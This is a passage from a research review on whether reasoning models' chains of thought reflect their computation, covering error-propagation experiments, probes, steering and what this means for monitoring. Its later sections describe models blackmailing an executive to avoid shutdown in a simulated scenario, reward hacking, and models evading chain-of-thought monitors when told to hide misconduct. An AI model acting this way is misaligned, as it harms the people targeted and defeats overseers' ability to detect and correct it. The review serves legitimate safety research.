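The split between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. A judge model classified many of these cases, and the share of bypass among Gemma's non-propagating continuations ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of the judge's instructions. The propagation label is much more reliable because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong. Two people independently labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations and agreed about propagation every time.

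The annotators also found a scoring fault. Of 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations that the software had labelled as propagating, 14 had reached the right answer, which the software had misread. In a random sample of 60 continuations, the annotators found propagation in 6 of 25 from BIG-Bench Hard, 4 of 27 from MMLU and none of 8 from GSM8K. The order matches the table, but the difference between six cases and four is far too small to rely on.

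Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence, because they all have the same four-option format and got the same kinds of corruption. Propagation was generally higher in subjects where Gemma was less accurate. It was 7.5% in high-school psychology (93% accuracy), 18.4% in clinical knowledge (75%), 35.2% in high-school physics (67%) and 52.2% in college mathematics (36%). There were exceptions, such as electrical engineering, which had less propagation than high-school physics despite its lower accuracy (60%).

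### Separating difficulty from the kind of corruption

In the original experiment, only GSM8K chains received numerical errors. The other two datasets received misleading text, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer or a reversed conclusion. Propagation on GSM8K could therefore have been low because numerical errors are easy to ignore. To find out, Jia and Mu added text corruption on GSM8K and numerical corruption on multistep arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. These are Gemma's propagation rates:

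| Corruption | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Numerical errors propagated 16 times as often on the harder task. The size of the error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as doubling it. But the kind of corruption mattered a lot on the harder task, where text corruptions propagated less often than on MMLU.

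The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to 28,584 of Gemma's continuations:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁·type + β₂·difficulty + β₃·type·difficulty,

where *p* is the probability of propagation, type is numerical or text, and difficulty has four ranks, from GSM8K to multistep arithmetic. They measured each term's contribution by how much it reduced the deviance, a standard measure of how badly such a model fits. Type reduced it by 29, difficulty by 3,567 and the interaction by 14. Difficulty therefore accounts for 98.8% of the explained deviance.

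That is a share of the variation the regression explains, not of all the variation in the outcomes. The published rates imply a total deviance of roughly 32,000, of which the whole regression explains about 11%. Some of the rest is chance, and some reflects differences between tasks that share a rank. Within BIG-Bench Hard, for example, propagation under text corruption ranged from 16% on a sarcasm task to 97% on geometric shapes, although the scoring fault may have inflated the higher figures.

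The regression also places multistep arithmetic at the top of the difficulty scale using only its numerical corruptions, which propagate most. Difficulty's share is still 97.1% when that rank is merged with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard, so the main result holds. It is less clear what "difficulty" measures. In the apple problem, the question states how many apples she buys, so the model can recover by looking back. An intermediate result in a long calculation isn't in the question, so the model has to redo the calculation to notice an error. Harder tasks may propagate errors partly because they offer fewer chances to check.

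### Llama and a reasoning model

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows the same pattern at higher rates. Its accuracy is almost the same on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and so is the rate at which it propagates errors. Numerical errors propagated in about 12% of cases on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic. Jia and Mu describe difficulty as relative to the model and measure it by the model's accuracy, but accuracy only partly explains propagation. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard are both right a little over half the time, but Gemma propagates errors about three times as often.

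One part of the replication failed because 97.7% of the continuations were empty when the researchers inserted text asserting a wrong answer into Llama's GSM8K chains. Llama treated the assertion as the final answer and stopped. The paper excludes these cases from its main results. They look similar to the copying of stated answers that Garcia found in models of this size.

The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, by contrast, seldom propagated errors. It propagated them less often on MMLU than on GSM8K, although its accuracy was only modestly higher on MMLU. It still propagated them most often on BIG-Bench Hard, its hardest dataset. The paper attributes the low rates to reinforcement learning that taught the model to check itself. But this model learned to reason by fine-tuning on text from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so reinforcement learning shaped it only indirectly.

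A simpler possibility is that the DeepSeek model ignored the errors because it already had the answer. The model reasons at length in a marked thinking section before writing out a tidy solution, and the researchers corrupted steps in the solution. If the thinking section stayed in the context, it probably contained the answer, so ignoring a later error would require no self-checking. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats errors in its chain of thought. The researchers also kept only solutions with at least four steps, which removed many of the easier multiple-choice questions.

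Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, come closer to testing that. They disrupted reasoning models' own chains at fixed points on mathematics, science and logic problems. The models usually recovered, and larger ones did so more reliably. Expressions of doubt seemed to help. Paraphrasing that suppressed them lowered performance, while other disruptions prompted doubt and then recovery. This supports the idea that reasoning models resist errors, whatever explains the DeepSeek result.

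### What the probes detected

Jia and Mu also trained probes to predict which of the three outcomes would follow, using Gemma's activations just before, at and just after the corrupted step. They kept all continuations of a question on the same side of the train-test split, which avoids the leak that may have raised the importance probes' scores.

The best probe for propagation was 86.2% accurate and the best for bypass was 79.4% accurate. A probe for all three outcomes reached 75.3%, only about 8 points better than always choosing the most common label in a sample that was mostly bypass. In a sample with the same mix of outcomes as the full data, probes beat always choosing the most common label by 13 to 29 points. Part of this improvement could come from probes detecting which task a question belongs to. Based on the published rates, knowing only which dataset a question came from would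 improve predictions of bypass by about 9 points.

An earlier version of the three-way probe had scored 99.9%. Its labels came from a keyword rule that counted words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of self-correction. Some of the corrupted MMLU steps contained those words, so the label often depended on which corruption the researchers had used. After the judge model relabelled the ambiguous cases, the same kind of probe on the same activations scored 75.0%. Most of the apparent success had come from detecting the corruption method.

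This is a clear case of the fourth reading, in which a probe picks up the labelling procedure. Keeping each question in only one half of the data could not reveal the fault, because the same corruptions appeared in both halves. Training on random labels, the control that Nikankin and colleagues used, could not reveal it either. Their labels come from a different procedure and show no sign of the same mistake, but their probes' accuracy on held-out steps cannot rule out a subtler one.

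The figures fell again when human labels were used. On 198 continuations labelled by a person, the bypass probe was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always predicting bypass. The probe's 95% interval, 59.8% to 72.9%, includes that baseline. The probe did well on MMLU, matched the baseline on GSM8K and fell below it on BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers suspect that the excess of GSM8K in the training sample explains the last result, but they have not retrained the probe to check.

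### Steering that mostly failed

If a direction in the activations controls whether the model follows a step, moving the activations along it should turn bypass into propagation or the reverse. Jia and Mu tested this on 66 cases of each outcome. They took the direction that a linear probe used to detect propagation at layer 21, scaled it to length 1, and added it during generation at strengths from −10 to 10.

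None of the 726 runs on bypass cases ended in a wrong answer. Between 88% and 97% of the propagating cases stayed wrong, depending on the steering strength, and steering along a random direction gave similar results. There were too few self-correcting cases to draw a conclusion. Steering at eight other layers also had no effect, although that test used mostly bypass cases and a maximum strength of 5.

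The behaviour might depend on several directions at once, so the researchers next tried sets of two, four and eight. With eight directions taken from the probe, at the strongest negative setting, 14 of 57 propagating cases flipped (about 25%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 37%). Bypass cases still barely changed.

Even the 25% needs some caution, because it is the highest result from many combinations of direction sets and strengths, and the random controls cover only single directions. Many of the questions were also multiple-choice, so a strong disturbance could sometimes produce the right letter by luck. Still, a second set of eight directions had less effect at the same strengths, which suggests that the choice of directions made some difference.

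### Why the two steering results differ

Zhao and colleagues steered a distilled Qwen model to use a corrupted step that it had been ignoring, and about half of the answers flipped. In Jia and Mu's terms, this turned bypass into propagation. In Gemma, steering along a single direction never did this, and steering along sets of directions did it in at most about 8% of cases, though the experiments differ in almost every respect.

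| | TrueThinking direction | Error-propagation direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it separates | Steps with a very large effect on the answer from steps with none | Continuations that follow an error from those that do not |
| How it is built | Difference between two averages, at its natural length | Weights of a probe, at a fixed length of up to 10 |
| Where it acts | All tokens of one step | Activations during generation, not confined to one step |
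| Outcome | Answer forced straight after the step | Answer after the model finishes its reasoning |
| Models | Reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | An instruction-tuned model with 9 billion |

The way of building the direction probably matters. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for detecting and changing truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They used a family of directions,

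*w*(λ) ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the averages of two groups, Σ describes how activations vary within the groups, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for that variation, which helps to tell the groups apart. A very large λ leaves just the difference between the averages. At equal side effects on unrelated text, steering worked best nearer the plain difference than detection did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

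A probe's weights may therefore be a poor choice for steering, and Zhao and colleagues' simple difference a better one. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because one of Jia and Mu's sets of directions included the difference between averages and moved fewer cases than the set built from probe weights.

The angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best controls it also seems to depend on the behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found an angle near zero for output format and about 83 degrees for hallucination. At 83 degrees, a push along the detecting direction would move the activations only about 12% as far along the controlling direction as an equal push along the controlling direction itself. Nobody has measured this angle for whether a model follows a step.

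Steering strength may be just as important. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average variance within a group was about 0.01 per dimension in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Over thousands of dimensions, a typical activation would lie about 6 units from its group's average in Llama and several thousand units away in Gemma. Adding a steering vector of length 10 would therefore be a large change in Llama and a negligible one in Gemma. Gemma-2-9B may have a different scale from its successor, but if the scales are even roughly similar, the steering was too weak. That would be consistent with an effect appearing only at the strongest setting. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving their steering vector at its original length, which varies with the scale of the model's activations.

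Zhao and colleagues also used an outcome measure that was more likely to show an effect. They asked for an answer straight after the corrupted step, before the model could write out a correction. Gemma could continue reasoning, and on GSM8K it could recompute the result from the question. Steering might therefore have made Gemma briefly attend more to an error without changing its final answer.

The same difference helps explain the results of the random controls. Random vectors often corrected Zhao and colleagues' misled models because disrupting the corrupted step was enough. In Jia and Mu's propagating cases, the model still had reasoning to complete after the error, and adding a random vector did not help it do so.

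The failure in Gemma is therefore only weak evidence against an internal control in reasoning models, but the success in Qwen does not show that such a control would change the outcome when the model continues reasoning for many more steps. Applying the continuation test to the TrueThinking direction in the same Qwen model would address both doubts.

### Whether early or late steps matter more

The studies also disagree about how a step's position relates to its importance. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps have higher scores on average. Jia and Mu found that errors a quarter of the way through the chain propagated in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters.

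Much of this is because forced answering gives early steps little chance to affect the answer. If the model can continue, a bad opening plan can misdirect all the later steps. In the continuation test, propagation rose from 19.7% when one or two steps remained to 41.0% when nine or more remained.

Position may then contribute very little. Among continuations with three or four steps left, the propagation rate was 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones. The paper attributes the high rate for late errors to short chains on hard puzzles. But a chain with three or four steps left at the three-quarter mark has about 12 to 16 steps, so these should be some of the longest chains. Either way, hard puzzles are common among these chains, and the samples are too small to separate the effects of position, remaining steps and difficulty.

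Other experiments give mixed evidence. Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models recover less well from early disruptions. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy falls substantially when the first step is wrong. However, the researchers created that first step by moving a finished conclusion to the front and altering it, so the model could have been copying a stated answer.

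*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found the opposite on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B. A numerical error in the last of four steps lowered accuracy by about 52%, compared with 15% for an error in the second. The answer-line effect probably explains this, because GSM8K solutions tend to end by stating the result. In Garcia's test of 60 synthetic problems whose chains did not end that way, corrupting the first third of the chain lowered accuracy by 77 percentage points.

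*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that steps contribute almost nothing after a point 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. It cuts chains short to measure this, so a step can seem useless because the earlier ones were already enough.

Most of the disagreement comes from what the model can do next in each test. Late steps have more influence on the answer when the model must give it immediately, while early steps have more influence on the reasoning that follows. So a probe trained on True-Thinking Scores would tend to mark late steps as important, and one trained on continuation results would tend to mark early ones.

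### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues found that performative reasoning depends on task difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues concluded that model family has more influence than difficulty on where in the chain an answer settles. The two studies selected different chains and measured different things. Scalena and colleagues give the commitment boundary as a share of the chain's length, so it depends on how much the model writes after reaching its answer. A model that habitually adds long checks will have an early boundary on both easy and hard problems.

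Their data are also consistent with an effect of task difficulty. GPT-OSS-20B's boundary varied by 25 percentage points across datasets. That is more than the 20-point gap between its earliest boundary and the latest one in Gemma's usual range. GPT-OSS chains with more intermediate guesses were also longer on three of the four datasets. Scalena and colleagues suggest that complex tasks may involve less performative reasoning because the model spends more of the chain choosing between candidate answers.

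The regression behind the 98.8% figure used only Gemma, so it cannot settle the matter. Across Jia and Mu's three models, propagation on BIG-Bench Hard ranged from 16.8% to 65.5%. That range is wider than Gemma's across the three datasets and close to Llama's range across them. The DeepSeek figures come from a different part of the output, but Gemma and Llama alone differ by about 25 points.

Other comparisons also show large differences between models given the same tasks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* built four artificial tasks and measured how often removing a step changed the answer. On reviews with conflicting cues, such as bad acting in a beautiful story, this happened 28% to 35% of the time for Claude Opus, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. For MiniMax-M2.5, it happened at least 66% of the time on every task and 100% of the time on reviews with a single obvious cue. Those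 reviews are trivial, so difficulty in the ordinary sense cannot explain the result. But MiniMax also scored 0% when it had to answer without a chain of reasoning, which may mean that it could not handle the format.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that Llama and DeepSeek models depended on their chains of thought, while a Gemma model reached high accuracy without depending on its own. It used three tasks, two of them synthetic, with 100 examples each. The Gemma model that Jia and Mu tested did depend on its chain when the questions were hard enough, so differences between model families on one set of tasks may partly reflect how hard those tasks are for each model.

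Whether a model needs its written steps probably depends largely on how difficult the task is for that model. Training probably affects how much the model writes after it has an answer and how readily it recovers from an error. Neither factor can be ranked above the other in general, because their relative importance depends on which models and tasks a study includes.

### From small models to large ones

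Jia and Mu's main results come from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters that write short, numbered solutions. These results, especially the MMLU comparison, show that the same model may ignore its steps on some tasks and follow them on others. The exact rates are unlikely to hold for other models. A much stronger model would find most of these questions easy and would probably bypass more of the errors. Von Recum and colleagues' finding that larger models recover better supports this, as does the near disappearance of answer copying in Garcia's 32-billion-parameter model.

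The inserted errors are also unlike a model's own mistakes. For example, Gemma would be very unlikely to write on its own that the Golgi apparatus is the cell's main source of energy, as one of the corrupted steps does. *Thought Branches* found that sentences written by researchers had much less effect than alternatives the model had generated, so large models may be influenced more by their own errors than by planted ones.

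Comparing model sizes on the same questions is also difficult because the questions are easier for larger models. Boppana and colleagues excluded GPQA-Diamond from their comparison of the smaller DeepSeek models because it was too hard for those models to produce usable results. On MMLU-Redux, the smaller models' text lagged less behind their activations, particularly in the first half of the chain, as expected if they had more left to work out.

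A different test provides evidence of a similar pattern in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. On GPQA-Diamond, its final answer became decodable only gradually, at about the same rate as the text revealed it. A model of that size can still need its chain of thought when the questions are hard enough, but this result does not show whether it would follow an error in that chain.

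## What hidden importance means for monitoring

People read chains of thought for two purposes. One is detection, as when a company wants to know whether its model is planning to cheat, deceive or cause harm. The other is reconstruction, as when a doctor wants to know which symptoms a model's diagnosis depends on. Decorative steps directly damage reconstruction, but they damage detection less.

A monitor may need only one revealing sentence to detect misbehavior. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had a language model read the chains of thought of coding agents and look for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. This method could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs, and it worked even when the monitor was weaker than the model it was reading.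 According to Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, models that misbehave often write lines such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". If a model writes "Let's hack" and then tampers with a test, the line is useful evidence even if the model would have tampered without writing it.

To reconstruct how a model reached its answer, a reader has to know which lines of its reasoning affected that answer. In the octagon example from Zhao and colleagues, every step of the model's check on its result had an importance score of almost zero. A reader who didn't know this would conclude that the model had checked its result, and would probably trust the result more.

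Both purposes matter when someone has caught misconduct and wants to prevent it from recurring. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Anyone can see the misconduct in the refund, but the developer needs to fix the decision one step earlier. On Who&When, a benchmark of agent failures, the best methods identify the responsible step only about 14% of the time.

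### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give two reasons why a model's chain of thought may reveal misconduct. The model may tend to think out loud, which helps monitoring but could change with training, or it may need to think out loud because it cannot do the task otherwise.

The argument from need follows from how information moves through a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. Inside the network, information moves only upwards through the layers, so later tokens can use an earlier activation only at layers above the one that produced it. A result that first appears at layer 20 of a 30-layer model can therefore feed at most ten more layers of computation, however many tokens follow. To use the result in lower layers, the model has to write it down. Any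 series of dependent operations too long for one pass through the layers must therefore go through the text.

Korbak and colleagues add that people can by default understand a model's chain of thought, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. This observation applies to current models, and further training could change that. They also warn that the chain of thought may contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating reasoning stays in the activations.

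The main finding of Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) is the title of their paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. This fits Jia and Mu's result that a model ignores errors in its chain of thought on easy tasks and follows them more often on hard ones. If the most serious harms require long planning, the chain of thought should be most informative in those cases. But some harmful actions need little reasoning, such as approving a payment that an agent already has permission to make.

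The argument also shows only that some of the text matters. It holds for a chain of 97 steps with a core of 14, but a reader would still have to find those 14 steps.

### How far developers rely on readable reasoning

OpenAI's public assessment of chain-of-thought monitoring became less favorable during 2026. In December 2025, the company published 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can use a model's chain of thought. In March 2026, it described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training works in new situations, but wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing".

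*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes three changes in models that affect monitoring. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool calls that the company has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning at all. The last change bears most directly on step importance, because a model that can solve a problem without a written chain may still write one, and more of its steps may then be decorative.

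The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, on competition problems without a chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute estimated that Astra could solve problems that take humans 30.9 minutes half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also obeyed instructions restricting what it wrote in its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, although this control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

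OpenAI's own tests support the argument from need, within limits. When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide misconduct, the model sometimes evaded the monitors, especially on tasks that needed little reasoning. In another test, Astra had to work secretly on mathematics problems that it could not solve without a chain of thought, and a monitor that read both the chain and the actions caught it every time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and calls for ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

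Anthropic seems to rely less on readable reasoning. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists "opaque reasoning" among the capabilities relevant to risk. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the safety organisation Redwood Research writes that the claims in Anthropic's risk report do not depend much on monitorability. Redwood Research also says Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during training. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make later chains less trustworthy as evidence.

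The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to publish evaluations of monitorability and, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". OpenAI similarly aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on its models' chains. These policies protect the honesty of the text, but they do not show which parts of an honest text affected the result.

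### Testing whether a stated motive matters

*Thought Branches*, by Uzay Macar, Paul Bogdan and colleagues, provides the best evidence that readers can misjudge a step's importance in a case of misconduct. It studies simulated blackmail, using a scenario adapted from earlier work. A model called Alex manages email at a consulting firm and learns that the chief technology officer, Kyle, will erase Alex at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him, and their chains of thought contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader would naturally take that as the reason for the threat.

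For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Ordinary resampling is weak here because a model that omits a sentence may express the same idea a few lines later, so the comparison includes many continuations that still contain the idea.

They therefore measured resilience, the number of rounds of resampling that an idea survives. Suppose they regenerate the chain from "My primary goal is survival" and the new text later contains "I have to prevent the wipe." If the two sentences are similar enough, they regenerate again from the later one. They repeat this until no similar sentence appears, or until they reach a fixed limit. They then calculate a stricter form of counterfactual importance,

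*D*( answers when nothing like *S* appears from that point on ‖ answers with *S* ),

where *D* is the same divergence as in *Thought Anchors*. The earlier measure required only the immediate replacement to differ in meaning from *S*, whereas this one requires the idea to be absent from everything that follows.

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was also tiny, about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmailed Kyle in half the continuations, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a change of only about 3 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat to reveal the affair, were harder to remove and had more effect. The ordinary measure had shown little difference between types of sentence, so this pattern appeared only when the researchers kept ideas from coming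 back.

The labelling rules make the result more striking, because a plan that emphasised survival was counted as self-preservation and not as a plan. But removing a sentence about survival does not remove every possible source of the motive. The prompt still contains the instruction to consider what the situation means for Alex's ability to pursue its goals, and the emails about the wipe are still there, so the model could respond to these without mentioning survival. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot rule out a motive in the activations. Their evidence against the written sentences as a cause is stronger than their evidence against self-preservation itself.

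*Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses a judge model to infer from a reasoning chain whether a "self-preservation instinct" drove the decision. But under the scoring rule, the judge must consider only whether the final decision contains an action or statement that would preserve the model, and ignore earlier thoughts about survival. The result can show what the model chose, but a model might choose the same action for another reason.

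### Why edits by hand are a poor test

An investigator could also insert a sentence into the reasoning and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Macar and colleagues tried this with sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, suggested alternatives, paused or questioned the approach. Handwritten sentences had far less effect on the model's decisions than sentences the model generated itself.

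The two kinds of sentence differed much less in their immediate effects. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of its own. It changed its plan in the next few words after 64.7% of the handwritten ones and 67.4% of its own. Many handwritten sentences therefore changed the plan, but the change did not last until the decision. A sentence the model writes itself may also fit the situation better than a stock line such as "But wait, is this really the right approach?", so some of the difference could come from content.

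An edit that fails to change a model's behavior is poor evidence that its chain of thought has no influence. A developer who inserts ethical reminders into a chain should check the model's final action as well as its next sentence, because the model may follow a reminder at first and then abandon it.

### Influence that no single step reveals

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of that chain into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish it 100 times, and repeated this with one more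 sentence of the chain each time.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more sentences were copied. The word "Wait" was also 30% less common in hinted chains, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider. Under this interpretation, called nudged reasoning, the hint slightly affects many choices about which facts to recall and when to backtrack. Each step adds only a little, so a monitor that checks for a single lie, or a probe that checks for a few important steps, may find nothing.

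Reading many chains together can reveal such an influence even if no single chain states a bias. The researchers had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a gender and ethnicity. They generated 500 chains for each version of eight résumés, grouped similar sentences and measured how each group changed the chance of an interview. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified strongly reduced that chance. Differences between what the model wrote about candidates with Black female names and those with White male names statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in its decisions. The relationship was significant for five of the eight résumés.

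The same data show why an explicit conclusion in the reasoning is a poor guide to what caused a decision. After "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence had very little effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

### How well people identify influential steps

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested human readers on reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. The chains solved 15 grade-school mathematics problems, so readers could follow them without special knowledge. For each target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target again without randomness. A judge model then rated the new sentence's similarity to the original out of 10. The deleted sentence counted as influential if the rating was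 2 or lower, and as not influential if it was 8 or higher.

Eighty people, most with at least a bachelor's degree, then answered 50 questions. Each question showed the problem, the chain up to the target and four marked sentences, exactly one of which was influential. Participants also saw how the target would begin without the influential sentence, which should have made the task easier. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A scientific education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference to accuracy.

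Agreement among readers did not help much. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, but 42% of 25 is not a whole number.) Participants were right 37.8% of the time on chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on those from Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that readers' expectations misled them on those chains, although each model supplied only about half of the questions.

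One question shows what may have gone wrong. The target sentence, from a chain about a runner called James, is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model begins its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Another option, an earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, looks like the obvious source, but deleting it does not change the target, probably because the problem also states the length.

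The readers may have understood the logic of the solution and still failed the test. The test measures which deletions change the next sentence, and a model could easily write a different next sentence and reach the same answer. It also has the redundancy problem, as does any test that deletes one step at a time. The result is good evidence that people cannot predict how a model's text will respond to edits, but it doesn't show that they would be equally bad at finding the steps that the final answer depends on. The closest evidence on that task is that Gemini was at most 60% accurate at predicting which steps Nikankin and colleagues had labelled removable.

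Text-based judgements of safety have problems too. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compared ways of predicting whether a reasoning model's final response would be safe. A linear probe on activations from the chain of thought did significantly better than people, capable language models and text classifiers, and it worked well even early in the chain. This result concerns misconduct rather than mathematics, and the probe predicts whether the response will be safe, not which steps lead to it. Boppana and colleagues' probes, which often identified an answer before a text monitor did, have the same limitation.

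### What an importance probe could add

A reader could use an importance probe to decide which steps to check. The model computes its activations while it writes, so a developer could score each step as it appears with almost no extra computation. Resampling a 100-step chain, by comparison, requires generating about 10,000 continuations (100 per step). Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the core of a chain may be more informative to monitor than the whole text.

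The probe's accuracy of just over 80% sounds high enough for this purpose, but it comes from tests with equal numbers of important and removable steps. In real chains, important steps are much rarer. Suppose that 20 steps out of 100 are important and that the probe is right about 82% of each kind. It flags 0.82 × 20 = 16.4 important steps and 0.18 × 80 = 14.4 removable ones. Only about 16 of the 31 flagged steps are important, and about four important steps are missing from the list. If *r* is the share of important steps in the chain and *a* is the probe's accuracy on both kinds, the share of flagged steps that are important is

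*ra* / [*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)].

The next table applies this formula with *a* = 0.82.

| Important steps per 100 | Steps flagged | Flagged steps that are important | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| 20 | 31 | 16 | 53% |
| 10 | 24 | 8 | 34% |
| 2.5 | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The last row is close to what Du and colleagues found under resampling, where fewer than one step in 40 was consequential. The second row may also overstate how well the probe works, because it leaves out the steps that Nikankin and colleagues did not label. If the probe performed at chance on those steps, about 11 (40%) of the 28 steps it flagged in an average GPT-OSS prefix on HARP would be important.

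The probe is still useful. In the example with 20 important steps, about half of the steps it flags are important, compared with one in five steps picked at random. Only about 5% of the 69 unflagged steps are important. An investigator could also resample only around the 31 flagged steps, generating continuations from just before and just after each one. This would take between 3,200 and 6,200 continuations, depending on how many flagged steps are next to each other, instead of about 10,000 to test every step.

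For detection, however, hiding the steps that an importance probe doesn't flag would be a mistake. "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail, so an accurate probe should give it a low score, but a safety team would certainly want to read it. The same applies to an admission of cheating that comes after the model has decided to cheat. A probe should change the order in which people read a chain of thought, or help them choose which steps to check more closely, while another monitor still reads the whole text.

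### What researchers have not tested

Nearly all of the probe results come from mathematics problems, where the labels depend on a known answer. Managing someone's email has no single right answer. To label an email agent's steps, researchers would have to choose an outcome, such as whether the agent sends a threat, and measure how each step changes the probability of that outcome. Nikankin and colleagues suggest studying coding and open-ended problems next, but that work would not necessarily cover misconduct.

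The blackmail experiments measured how much each sentence affected a harmful decision, and those measurements could serve as labels for training a probe. But every chain responds to the same scenario, so the probe might learn only that sentences about Kyle's affair tend to matter. Testing it on a different kind of misconduct would show whether it had learned anything more general.

Work on agents also shows that activations can be a worse guide to behaviour than text, which is some reason not to prefer activations as a general rule. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to respect locks that could change while it worked. Writing fresh reasoning before each action reduced violations far more than keeping its earlier reasoning. The agent's actions followed its written reasoning, while readouts of its internal state in runs without reasoning did not explain what it did. Those readouts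 were about the state of the task, not the importance of steps, so the result does not contradict the importance probes.

Another problem is that outsiders cannot read the activations of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. In the model-swapping experiments, Nikankin and colleagues could predict one model's labels from another model's activations, so an outside auditor could partly get around this by running a closed model's chain through an open model and applying a probe there. But the auditor would need the original chain, and OpenAI has hidden the raw chains of its reasoning models from users since the first one, partly to avoid pressure to make them look acceptable. Even the summaries can be missing, as up to 80% were on long simulated cyberattacks in the UK institute's tests of Astra.

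Training could also change what a probe measures. If a developer rewarded a model for a particular probe score, the model might learn to produce that score without changing how it uses its steps. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding chains for looking safe creates a similar risk for the text. Using monitors to choose between training runs can apply the same pressure less directly. *Drop the Act* already used a probe to filter chains during reinforcement learning. A developer who trains with one probe would at least need to keep a separate test of importance, such as resampling, out of training and check that the two still agree.

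Shortening chains might make them harder to monitor, even if a higher share of the remaining steps is important. Nikankin and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on core steps, which would leave less decorative text to read. But the removed steps may include the connecting remarks that help people follow an argument. Astra already writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors, and the UK institute found more phrases with unclear meanings in its reasoning, although most of it was still understandable.

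### Using an imperfect signal alongside the text

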